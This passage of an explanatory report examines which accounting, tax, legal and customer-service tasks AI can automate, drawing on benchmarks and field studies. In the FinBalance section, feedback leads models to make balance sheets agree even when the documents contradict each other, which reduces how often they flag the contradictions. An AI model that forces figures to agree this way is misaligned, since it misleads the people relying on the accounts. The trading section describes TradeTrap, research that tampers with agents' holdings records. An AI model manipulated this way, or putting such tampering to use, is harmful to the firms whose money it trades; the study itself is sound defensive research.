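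Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, measured what happens when a model gets this kind of weak check as feedback. They gave six models 710 invented sets of business documents, such as invoices, bank statements and contracts. For 480 sets, the model had to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. In the other 230, the documents contradicted one another, and the right response was to identify the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank.

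OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with 46% of its balance sheets exactly right. Several models were better at writing entries than at adding them up. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheet was right in 7% of cases, but when a program added up the model's own entries, the result was right in 47%. This supports ICAEW's point about leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software.

Tumpati and colleagues then used a program to show three of the models where their balance sheets disagreed with their entries. After one chance to revise, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the models became worse at reporting contradictory documents, because the feedback pushed them to make the figures agree even when the documents were irreconcilable. The share of contradictory documents they identified correctly fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash,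 though the drop for Gemini could be chance.

These are older or smaller models, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the check would still test only whether the figures are consistent, not whether they are true.

A more recent test also suggests that a full close is harder than its parts. DualEntry, another seller of accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 tasks ranging from coding transactions to the month-end close. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a best score of 77.3%. In DualEntry's own ranking, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), the top model got about one task in six wrong. If a close had 12 steps, each with an 84% chance of being right, and nobody corrected any errors, only 12% of closes would be free of mistakes. DualEntry has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the controls it says AI needs.

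### What changed in firms that used AI

Accountants who use AI do not have to let it close the books alone. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms' accounting software could use AI to code transactions, summarise contracts and flag unusual entries. Compared with those who didn't use the AI, accountants who used it

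- supported 55% more clients a week,
- moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality,
- closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and
- kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed.

AI probably did not cause all of the 55% difference. Saving 8.5% of the working week leaves room for only about 9% more clients, even if accountants spend all the saved time on them. The firms chose whether to adopt AI, so the busiest or best-organised accountants may have adopted it first. The software may also have sped up work that the 8.5% doesn't cover. The software more plausibly caused the time saving, which came from data entry, a task that should be automated early under every view.

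The software attached a confidence score to each of its suggestions. Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The scores mean that checking takes much less time. If the software gives low scores to 100 of a client's 2,000 transactions, the accountant can review only those 100. By the strict definition of automation, the firm has then automated the coding of the other 1,900 transactions, while a person still decides the 100.

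This works only if the score is low when the AI is wrong and the accountant then reconsiders the AI's suggestion. Choi and Xie found that accountants tended to follow the suggestion even for uncertain transactions, although 62% of those surveyed said they worried about errors.

### Tax returns

Individual tax returns are the clearest case of rule-based work in accounting, and AI's results depend heavily on whether a language model or ordinary code applies the rules. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tests whether a model can complete a return when given all of the taxpayer's information. In July 2025, when the benchmark was released, the best model got fewer than a third of the returns right. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% exactly right on its own and 66% with web search, according to Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) in *Law And Order*.

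Han and colleagues then had GPT-6 write a program instead of completing the returns itself. They split each tax form into its boxes, and the model wrote a small function for each box from the official instructions. They ran the program on sample returns, compared every box with the known answer, and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong answer. On 51 new returns written by accountants, the finished program got 100% right.

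Tax rules made the program possible, but Han and colleagues needed the sample returns to get it right. The earlier attempt to translate tax rules into logic, in which every model got stuck at 31%, shows why. A wrong final figure shows only that there is a mistake somewhere in thousands of lines of code, while an answer for every box shows which rule the model misread.

A perfect score on 51 returns does not prove the program correct, because those returns tested only about 73% of the branches in the code and a mistake in a rarely used rule could go unnoticed. When Han and colleagues compared 50 of the functions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written with the human versions, 43 were provably equivalent and six were wrong. In the remaining case, the human version wrongly gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance instead of $200,000.

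A program also cannot detect a second job that a taxpayer forgot to mention. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests whether an AI agent can find such missing facts. It has 55 invented taxpayers and 3,142 rules, and the agent starts with only some of the facts. A simulated taxpayer supplies the rest, but answers only the exact question the agent asks. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best current score for getting every key box right, at 64.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result on 81.8% of returns. Some of those returns must therefore contain a wrong box further up, so a correct final tax figure, like a balanced ledger, is only weak evidence that the rest is right.

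A model that notices missing facts may still overlook contradictory ones. In an example from *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini correctly calculated that a taxpayer owed $6,621. It declined to answer when the researchers removed the taxpayer's income. But when they changed the case so that the taxpayer and their spouse filed both jointly and separately, which is impossible, the model again answered $6,621.

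Corporate returns involve more argument about which rules apply. In September 2026, the best model scored 77.64% on a corporate tax test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. The questions come from the work of corporate tax departments, on matters such as reorganisations and penalties, and Vals AI grades the answers against experts' rubrics. Models did best on calculations, and worst on filing requirements and on deciding which rules apply. If AI automates rule-based tasks first, this is the order to expect within a single job.

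Clients need tax calculations to be right every time. Rivet, a tax company, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro got 74.3% of calculations right on one attempt, but only 22.6% when all five attempts had to be right. The second figure matches what five independent attempts would give (0.743⁵ ≈ 0.226), so Rivet may have calculated it instead of measuring it. If the model tends to get the same questions right or wrong each time, the true figure would be higher.

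### Audit and the signature

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatements, errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. AI can already do parts of this work, such as picking a sample once somebody has set the criteria, as in the GDPval audit task. Deciding what might be wrong, and how large an error must be to matter, is harder to automate.

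A common rule of thumb in auditing sets materiality, the threshold above which an error matters, at 5% of profit before tax, so a company with a profit of $4 million has a threshold of $200,000. If its profit falls to $100,000 on sales of $80 million, the rule gives $5,000, and the auditor would spend weeks investigating trivial errors. Many auditors would switch to a percentage of sales, and half a percent gives $400,000. Somebody has to decide which figure suits this company's lenders and shareholders. ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025) judged that nobody had yet made the case for using chatbots to calculate materiality or identify the risks of misstatement. That was more than a year ago, and the models have improved a great deal since.

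Even if AI did all of this audit work well, a partner would still have to sign the opinion on behalf of the firm. If the accounts are badly wrong, investors may sue the firm, and a regulator may fine it or bar the partner from auditing. Nobody can sue a language model or take away its licence, so the partner needs to know what evidence supports the opinion and be able to defend it years later.

Liability for the audit opinion protects the job of the partner who signs it better than the jobs of the people who prepare the work. Suppose an audit takes 1,000 hours: 600 to collect documents and test samples, 250 to review that work, and 150 to plan the audit and reach the opinion. If AI takes over collection and testing and the review takes as long as before, 400 hours remain. If the partner trusts the AI less than they trusted junior staff and doubles the review time, 650 hours remain. Liability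 would add some review work, but the firm would still need far fewer people for testing.

How much the partner has to review depends on how easily the work can be traced. An opinion article in Accounting Today argues for AI that links every output to a source document and lets a person inspect or override each step. Those links have to be correct, but in FinBalance, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the correct account and amount. An auditor who followed the wrong links would have to find the real evidence by hand, which could take longer than testing the entry from scratch.

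The same article asks how young accountants will develop the judgement to sign an audit opinion if they only supervise AI. This is an example of Catalini and colleagues' argument that checking becomes more expensive as people lose practice. Firms could train juniors on past audits with known mistakes, but they would have to pay for training that juniors used to get from routine work.

### Analysing a company

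Financial analysts interpret accounts that others have prepared and audited. Two analysts can read the same filing and emphasise different things, so their work rarely has an answer key. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make one automatically. One AI agent finds an analysis that public filings support and works out the answer from exact quotations. A second agent has to reach the same conclusions from the same quotations without seeing the first agent's answer. Another agent compares the two answers and traces any differences before the system writes the question. A model attempting the question has to find the evidence itself.

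The system produced 1,000 finance tasks. Finance experts reviewed 186 of them and considered 93.5% of those sound. Training a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, on successful attempts at 400 tasks raised its pass rate on new tasks from 6.7% to 21.3%. On Finance Agent Benchmark v2, a separate test of analysts' work, its pass rate rose from 29.6% to 51.9%. Developers can therefore create checkable practice tasks for a field that has few of them, so the lack of an answer key seems more likely to add to the cost of training than to prevent it.

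But the system can only include questions that public documents can settle. It dropped nearly a third of the candidate questions that reached one early stage because the sources did not support them. A high score on the remaining questions would not show that AI can handle questions that analysts argue about.

Current models still fail many of the tasks. On a subset of them, xAI's Grok 4.7 passed 66.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 54.5%. A single wrong or unsupported statement can fail an otherwise good answer.

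One task is to determine whether a 33% rise in the bad-loan reserve of SouthState, an American bank, over six months shows that its loans had become riskier. It doesn't, because total loans grew by 39% over the same period, mostly through loans the bank had acquired, and the reserve fell from 1.37% of loans to 1.31%. All six models in the original test reached that conclusion but still failed. Three claimed without evidence that the acquisitions had caused the change in the reserve, and the others made errors such as miscalculating a figure. A manager who knew which sentence to delete might accept some of these answers with that change.

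Longer tasks were not much harder. The pass rate stayed between 33% and 40% whether an answer had to contain five items or more than 20. Chen and colleagues had more success in making tasks difficult when they looked at the mistakes of the AI that built them. They identified five kinds of judgement that can change a conclusion:

- **Stocks and flows:** comparing the risk a bank carries on one date with the losses it suffers over a period.
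- **Undefined boundaries:** applying a word such as "significant" when the company never says what counts.
- **Double counting:** including the same item in two successive accounting adjustments.
- **Versions:** choosing between an original disclosure and a later revision.
- **Rounding:** testing an exact limit with rounded figures, so that a reported ratio of 3.0 could be just above or just below 3.

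The AI built new tasks based on these judgements, and they were the first on which it got the main conclusion wrong. The results are useful for identifying weaknesses, but four tasks and eight attempts are too few to measure how common those weaknesses are.

Even an explicit rule can be impossible to apply if one of its terms is undefined. Suppose an investment fund must sell a bank's bonds if the bank's distressed property loans exceed 10% of its capital. The bank has $5 billion of capital, so the limit is $500 million. The bank reports that its distressed loans are "limited" but doesn't define "distressed". It lists $240 million of loans on which payments are at least 90 days late, and $410 million on which borrowers are up to date only because the bank has given them more time. The fund has to sell only if both groups count as distressed.

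If only the late loans count, the total is 4.8% of capital and the fund keeps the bonds. If both groups count, the total is $650 million, or 13%, and the fund sells. The rule is clear and the arithmetic is easy, but the rule doesn't specify which loans to include. An agent could look for the fund's past decisions, or report both results and ask which meaning is intended. If it picks one meaning without mentioning the other, anyone who checks the calculation may find no error.

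A fund that counts distressed loans could define "distressed" as at least 90 days late, and ordinary software could then apply the rule. But a bank could keep a loan out of the count by extending its deadline on the 89th day, and the fund would have to decide whether that loan is also distressed. The fund could write a better rule to cover known cases like this one, but someone would still have to notice when a new case doesn't fit.

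Another VADE task is to decide whether analysts can rank the customer retention rates of two software companies, CrowdStrike and Snowflake. The correct answer is that they can't, because the companies measure retention in different ways. Responses can therefore be checked even though the rates aren't comparable. Only one of the six original models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed.

Clearer instructions also help. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) compares two versions of each task and finds that agents were generally more accurate on the one that left them less to decide. Their main difficulties were finding the right files, getting access to software and delivering the result in the right place. Mathematics was less of a problem. This modestly supports the frame view, although much of the added instruction was directions that an agent could learn from a firm's past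 work.

### Valuation and investment

Valuation combines an explicit formula with inputs that nobody can look up. A simple version values a company that will grow steadily for ever:

value = next year's cash / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a company will generate $10 million next year and investors require a return of 9%. The company is worth $167 million if growth is 3% a year and $200 million if it is 4%. A spreadsheet can do the calculation, but someone has to choose the growth rate. One percentage point changes the value by a fifth, and it may take a decade to learn which rate was closer. If a manager tells the AI to use 3%, the task becomes easy to automate because the manager has already made the difficult choice.

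A correct answer doesn't prove that the method was sound. *MBABench* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, includes a case in which an agent made a mistake but still reached the expected number because the quarterly values happened to be close together. The spreadsheet would give a wrong answer if those values moved apart, so anyone relying on it has to check the formulas as well as the result.

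Profit is a noisy score, as with the trading book, and how long luck can hide skill depends on the number of trades. Suppose a strategy wins $1 on 51% of its trades and loses $1 on the rest. After n trades, the typical random error in the share of wins is

0.5 / √n

n has to be 10,000 for the strategy's edge of one percentage point to be twice this error. A firm that makes 10,000 unrelated trades a day has reasonable evidence after one day, while a fund that makes 20 investments a year would need 500 years to gather as much.

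The verifiability view therefore predicts that machines will do well at buying and selling within seconds but improve slowly at choosing companies to own for ten years. Firms did hand much of the rapid trading to software long before language models.

Testing a strategy on old prices gives faster feedback, but the results can mislead. If a developer tries 100 worthless strategies, two or three will beat chance by at least twice the typical error through luck. A language model's training data may also include information about last year's markets, in which case the test partly measures what the model memorized. The developer can avoid this by testing only on prices from after the training ended, but then has to wait for new prices.

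A firm can limit its losses from a bad strategy by starting an agent with a small sum, but that protection depends on the agent having an accurate record of its holdings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews research on trading agents, including an experiment called TradeTrap that altered agents' records of their holdings. Small changes led to extremely concentrated bets and large losses without setting off the risk controls. Trading firms compare their records with the broker's every day, but the review found no study that tested whether this would catch errors planted in an agent's records. Ordinary software can make the comparison, and it could reveal a wrong holding the same day, long before the firm can judge the strategy by its profits.

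## Law

Legal work is full of written rules, but its hardest questions often have no agreed answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958, a rule that forbids people to take vehicles into a public park. The rule clearly keeps out cars, but lawyers could argue about a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. A general word such as "vehicle" has clear cases and borderline cases that its meaning doesn't settle, a feature of rules that Hart later called "open texture".

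More precise drafting can settle one case but create a problem in another. If the council defined a vehicle as anything with a motor, the rule would clearly cover the toy car, but it would also keep out electric wheelchairs. Hart thought the difficulty arises partly because people who write rules haven't settled all their aims. The councillors wanted a quiet park and never considered whether a child's fun was worth some noise, so a judge deciding about the toy car has to make that choice.

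Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. If residents wanted to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial, many people would doubt that the rule forbids it, although a truck is plainly a vehicle. Software that only matched words would get this wrong, but a language model might not, because its training text contains many discussions of why rules exist.

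Legal work can have a complete frame without clear rules or a reliable score. Explicit rules don't settle unclear cases, such as whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a toy car, and a developer has no correct answer to score a model against until a court has ruled. But the park keeper still has a well-framed task, which is to look at the toy car and let it in or turn it away.

### Four legal tasks

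As with the six office tasks, these ratings are judgements about the usual case.

| Task | Rule-based | Verifiable | Framed | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents for disclosure in a lawsuit | Low to medium | Medium: the answer is yes or no, but experts disagree | High | Low: a random sample can test the whole set |
| Reviewing a contract against a playbook | Medium | Low to medium | High | Medium: finding omissions means rereading the contract |
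| Legal research with citations | Medium | High for whether a case exists, low where courts conflict | High, once somebody has set the question | Seconds to look up a case, hours to confirm the whole answer |
| Advising whether to settle | Low | Low | Low | Very high |

If rule-based work is automated first, contract review and legal research should come before document sorting, because a playbook or a statute gives more explicit instructions than a request for every document about a subject. Document sorting should come first, or nearly first, if AI starts with tasks that have defined frames or results that are easy to check.

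### Sorting documents

Before an American trial, each side has to hand over documents the other has requested. Lawyers may have to decide which of a company's million emails are "responsive", meaning covered by a request.

Software was good at finding relevant documents long before ChatGPT. In 2009, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran an exercise with more than 800,000 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Two teams used software to answer five requests. On average, they found 77% of the relevant documents, and 85% of the documents they picked were relevant. Law students and professional reviewers, who judged samples of the same documents, found 59%, and only 32% of their picks were relevant. One professional missed an email in which an employee mentioned shredding until 11 in the morning, although the request covered document destruction.

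People on the software teams read only about 2% of the collection. One team's program learned from its reviewers' yes-or-no decisions, much as a spam filter does, so nobody had to write down what made a document responsive. In a 2012 ruling, a federal judge in New York cited Grossman and Cormack's analysis of the exercise, according to their *Selected Court Citations*.

Language models have made document review faster to set up. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison using 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. A document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence about whether a drug company had followed federal rules. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that a lawyer using a language-model tool spent about 18 hours and found 88% of the responsive documents. A team of 24 people using older machine-learning software spent 1,123 hours and found 64%.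 Keeling worked on the study and published this summary on the website of Relativity, which sells the tools.

The gap in accuracy is misleading. As Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out, the 64% counts only documents that both the older software and a human reviewer chose, while the 88% counts everything the language model chose. On equal terms, the shares of responsive documents found were:

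| Who makes the final decision | Language-model tool | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97% |

Cormack and Grossman trained another conventional program on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. It did about as well as the language model and ran in eight seconds once they had prepared the documents. The language model's advantage here is that it needs written instructions instead of thousands of labelled examples.

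People disagreed a great deal about which documents were responsive. In a random sample of 1,000 documents, the expert whose decisions served as the answer key marked 73 as responsive. The reviewers marked about 124, and only about 48 were on both lists. The expert also changed ten documents to responsive after seeing the language model's reasons for 151 on which the expert and the model had disagreed. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, objects that no second expert judged whether the model had corrected the first expert or merely persuaded them.

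In the same study, the human team's routine quality check falsely indicated that the team had found 100% of the responsive documents, because the check couldn't detect those that a reviewer had wrongly rejected. Only a random sample of the whole collection revealed the true figure. Such a sample takes little time compared with 1,123 hours of reading, but someone has to know that the standard check isn't enough.

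### Reviewing contracts

Checking a law firm's bills against a client's billing rules, like playbook review, involves comparing a document with the client's written standards. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) compared language models with lawyers and billing specialists on this task. The best models had an F-score of 81% on individual items, compared with 43% for the best group of people. The F-score is high only if a reviewer finds most of the problem items and raises few false alarms. The cost fell from an average of $4.27 per invoice to a few cents at most.

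Whitehouse and colleagues work for Onit, which sells legal software. Billing rules are also easier to apply than most playbooks, because a rule like "no first-class travel" is less open to interpretation than "liability must be reasonable".

A benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, covers harder contract work. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* that each task supplies an instruction, a client's documents and a description of the work to deliver, so the frame is largely complete. One public example, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), concerns a company up for sale. The agent has to read the company's contracts and report on every clause that restricts a change of owner or a transfer of the contract, such as one that lets a customer leave after the sale.

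The agents get nearly everything right but rarely finish a task without an omission or error. In November 2026, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria on 120 private tasks, but met all of them on only 27% of tasks. The two figures are easy to reconcile. If a task had 35 criteria and the agent had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all with probability

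0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27

At a 99% success rate per criterion, 70% of tasks would be finished. A small improvement in the underlying work could therefore quickly raise the share of finished tasks.

Gemini 4 Argon cost about $11 and took half an hour per task. Having a lawyer reread every contract to find the missing 4% would cost far more.

These scores depend heavily on the grading method. *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that legal work has no settled standard of evaluation. Some tests use rubrics, while others, like GDPval, have experts choose between two documents. A contract report that misses one point in 35 fails Harvey's test, but experts could still prefer it to a lawyer's report that misses two. Vals AI gives no score for human lawyers on Harvey's tasks.

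Results also depend on the model and setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index but finished only 5% of Harvey's tasks. An earlier version, Claude Fable 5, came first in Artificial Analysis's separate run in July, with 14.2%. The two runs used different software and graders, so the scores aren't comparable.

### Research and drafting

In trials with law students, AI first made legal work faster and later made it better. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly gave some students access to GPT-4 and graded all the work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

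The next trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), had 127 students complete six tasks, such as writing a legal memo and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. According to LawNext's (2025) account of the draft study, quality rose by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, on four tasks.

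Neither tool improved the quality of the one contract task, drafting a nondisclosure agreement. This result fits poorly with the frame view, since the task has a familiar form and a clear end. But all six tasks came with instructions, and the students may have known the standard wording for such agreements, leaving AI less to add. The trial also measured how much AI helped students rather than whether it could automate the tasks, and AI's unaided legal answers scored low in the MIT study.

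Newer agents can do legal research by themselves. By October 2025, Vals AI had found that AI products matched or beat lawyers' accuracy on a set of research questions (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). For Vals AI's harder *Legal Research Bench* (2026), practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points that each correct answer must contain, nine on average. Agents can search the web and a library of cases. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, covering every required point on 55.8% of the questions.

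In one sample question, a Virginia haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The trailers break down, their manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulier stops paying. A Virginia statute requires payment under this kind of lease whether or not the equipment works, even though the facts seem to favour the haulier. An agent that finds the statute can get most of the answer from it.

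Agents do worse when sources conflict. The models' average success rate was 28.4% overall but 20.7% on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagree. Every model did worse on those questions than on the others. Success was highest in health law (48.8%) and lowest in family law (15.9%). Family courts often apply broad standards, such as the best interests of the child, so open texture may be part of the reason. But there were only 22 family law questions, so the result may depend heavily on which ones the lawyers chose.

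### Invented cases

An AI's answer may cite a court case that doesn't exist, an error that takes seconds to detect. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, the lawyers stood by the decisions when the court questioned them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

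Others kept making the same mistake even though the case was famous. Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

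If a brief cites 20 cases, looking them all up takes just over three minutes, at about ten seconds each. By Catalini and colleagues' test, this work would fall in the safe zone, where both the AI and the checking are affordable. But people skip even a three-minute check if they think it is unnecessary. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa recounts how a lawyer on a team representing the insurer State Farm wrongly believed that an AI tool had checked its citations against a legal database, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings.

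Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases in the database involve people representing themselves. Some of these people may not know where to look up a case. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often lawyers fail to check AI's work.

Ordinary software could look up each citation and block a brief that cites a case it can't find. Better tools may already be reducing these errors. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits improved AI models and tools for the decline. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, though later additions could raise that number.

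A cited case can exist and still not support the argument, so someone has to read it. If reading a case takes 15 minutes, checking 20 cases takes five hours. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. Looking up the citations would not have exposed those statements. As fake cases become rarer, the remaining errors will probably be of this kind, which takes longer to find.

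### Advising on a settlement

Settlement advice combines a calculation with estimates that are hard to check. Suppose a client is suing for $500,000, has a 60% chance of winning and would spend another $80,000 on a trial. On average, going to trial is worth

0.6 × $500,000 − $80,000 = $220,000

If the chance of winning is 60%, an offer of $200,000 is therefore slightly too low for a client who cares only about the average result. If the chance is 50%, the trial is worth $170,000 and the client should accept. Even a win at trial wouldn't show that the 60% estimate was right.

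A developer could train a model on past verdicts, but the disputes that reach a verdict are unusual. When both sides expect the same result, they can usually save money by settling, so the cases that remain tend to be those where the two sides expected different results. Settlement terms are often confidential.

An insurer with thousands of similar car-accident claims can use its own record of settlements to test whether a model's 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time. The frame is also largely fixed, because the insurer wants to pay as little as it reasonably can. AI may therefore automate routine claims years before it automates advice to a family that is suing a hospital and wants an apology more than money.

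### Who answers for the work

American states license lawyers and generally forbid anyone else to represent another person in court. Lawyers may delegate research and drafting to assistants or software but must supervise the work and are responsible for it. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal in which the lawyer had cited two fictitious cases but denied using AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never established where the citations came from. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, and said that lawyers must verify their sources whether or not they use AI.

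Under this duty, AI can write a whole brief, but a lawyer remains responsible for checking it, so the work most worth giving to AI is work that a lawyer can check quickly. Licensing is a weaker barrier outside law firms. A company can usually review its own supply contracts without a lawyer, and people who represent themselves can use AI within the court's rules. Many of them can't get a lawyer, so without unchecked AI they may have no help at all.

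Supervision also requires lawyers who can still spot mistakes. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes an April 2026 trial with about 100 law students. Students who had used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise an unfamiliar area of law later did better at applying that law without AI. But when students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Gemini, many of the memos got slightly worse. The first result is somewhat reassuring, but the trial was too short to show what happens to lawyers who use AI for years.

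The legal evidence counts most against the rule-based view, because software became good at sorting documents early even though that work has few explicit rules. The work's defined frame helps explain this, but Harvey's tasks also have defined frames, and agents rarely complete them without a mistake. The two kinds of work differ more in how many mistakes a lawyer can accept. Disclosure has to be reasonable and proportionate to the case, so a search that misses an eighth of the documents may be good enough. A contract report that meets 96% of its criteria, however, may still omit the clause that lets the company's largest customer leave.

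This favours the view that costs and liability decide which tasks lawyers hand over to AI. Verifiability still affects how well AI does the work, since research agents struggle most with questions on which the authorities conflict. A supervising lawyer also has to read the most cases to check the answers to these questions, so firms have two reasons to hand them over late.

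## Operations and customer service

Operations staff answer customers, order stock and look after computer systems. Companies write procedures for much of this work, but these often don't cover difficult cases, such as a customer with two problems at once or a server that breaks down halfway through an update. A lawyer can usually check a contract report before sending it, but operations staff often have to act while a customer is waiting or a system is down.

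Three kinds of operations work differ in how easily an AI can practise them:

| Work | Written rules | Score | When mistakes show | Can an AI practise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers under a policy | Many | Whether the customer's records end up right | Minutes to weeks | Yes, with simulated customers |
| Running a small shop | Few | Profit | Weeks to months | Only in a simplified simulation |
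| Maintaining live computer systems | Many | Speed, reliability and correct data | Seconds to months | Partly, on a copy |

### Answering customers under a policy

*τ³-Bench* is the latest version of a widely used test of customer-service agents from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. An agent chats with a simulated customer, looks up records and makes changes, such as rebooking a flight. A program then checks whether the final records are correct. Under all three views, AI should automate this work early because it has written rules, an objective score and a defined frame.

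LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on an older set of support tasks for a phone company. The original airline tasks are a less reliable guide. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 had known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. The correct outcome can be hard to determine even when a policy exists.

Those tasks largely gave the agent its procedures and tools in advance. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 tasks at an invented bank where the agent has to find the policy itself in a collection of 698 documents. Some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The rules for that card and the customer's past transactions require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that freezes the card fails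 the task.

The best model passed 25.5% of these tasks in March 2026. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%. The models therefore had trouble both finding the rules and applying several of them in the right order. By the start of December, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

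An average score of about half doesn't mean that a firm has to toss a coin on every customer. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, and 20.6% when it had to succeed four times out of four. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the second figure would be

0.374⁴ ≈ 0.02

The real figure is ten times higher, so the model must succeed almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others. A bank could test which requests are in the first group and give the agent only those.

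The bank would also need to check how the agent reached the result, because the final records can be correct even if the agent skipped a legally required step. *CXBench* (2026) therefore grades agents on the process too. In one of its banking tasks, a customer reports an unauthorised payment, and the requirements for handling the report refer to particular statutes.

Agents also often do most of the work in other office procedures without getting all of it right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis tested agents on 657 workflows in support, operations, sales and other departments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 68.5% with partial credit but met every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the workflows.

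Customer service is harder to automate by voice than by text, for reasons that have little to do with rules, scores or frames. In March 2026, Sierra found that text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26% to 38% in realistic calls with background noise, interruptions and poor connections. The voice agents often misheard a letter in a name or email address, so the identity check failed and they could not continue. A company might therefore automate chat requests well before it automates the same requests by phone.

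### Support departments that use AI

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in customer support, examines a tool designed to help staff rather than replace them. It followed 5,172 support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

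The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best workers, so it could pass on habits that nobody had written into a manual, such as which question to ask first. This suggests that AI can help with support work even when the work doesn't follow explicit rules. The gains were largest on relatively rare problems, which individual workers had seldom seen but which appeared in the conversations the assistant had learned from. It might help less with very unusual problems, since there would be few examples to learn from.

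In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, as much work as 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

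Klarna kept the assistant and gave it more to do, although some commentators had taken the company's change of course as proof that the automation had failed. In November 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. Klarna has an interest in looking efficient to investors, but these figures suggest that it changed its mind about the last part of the work, where a bad answer can lose a customer, and kept the rest automated. The cost view predicts this pattern, although Klarna seems to have learned how much harm poor answers could do only after it had cut back on staff.

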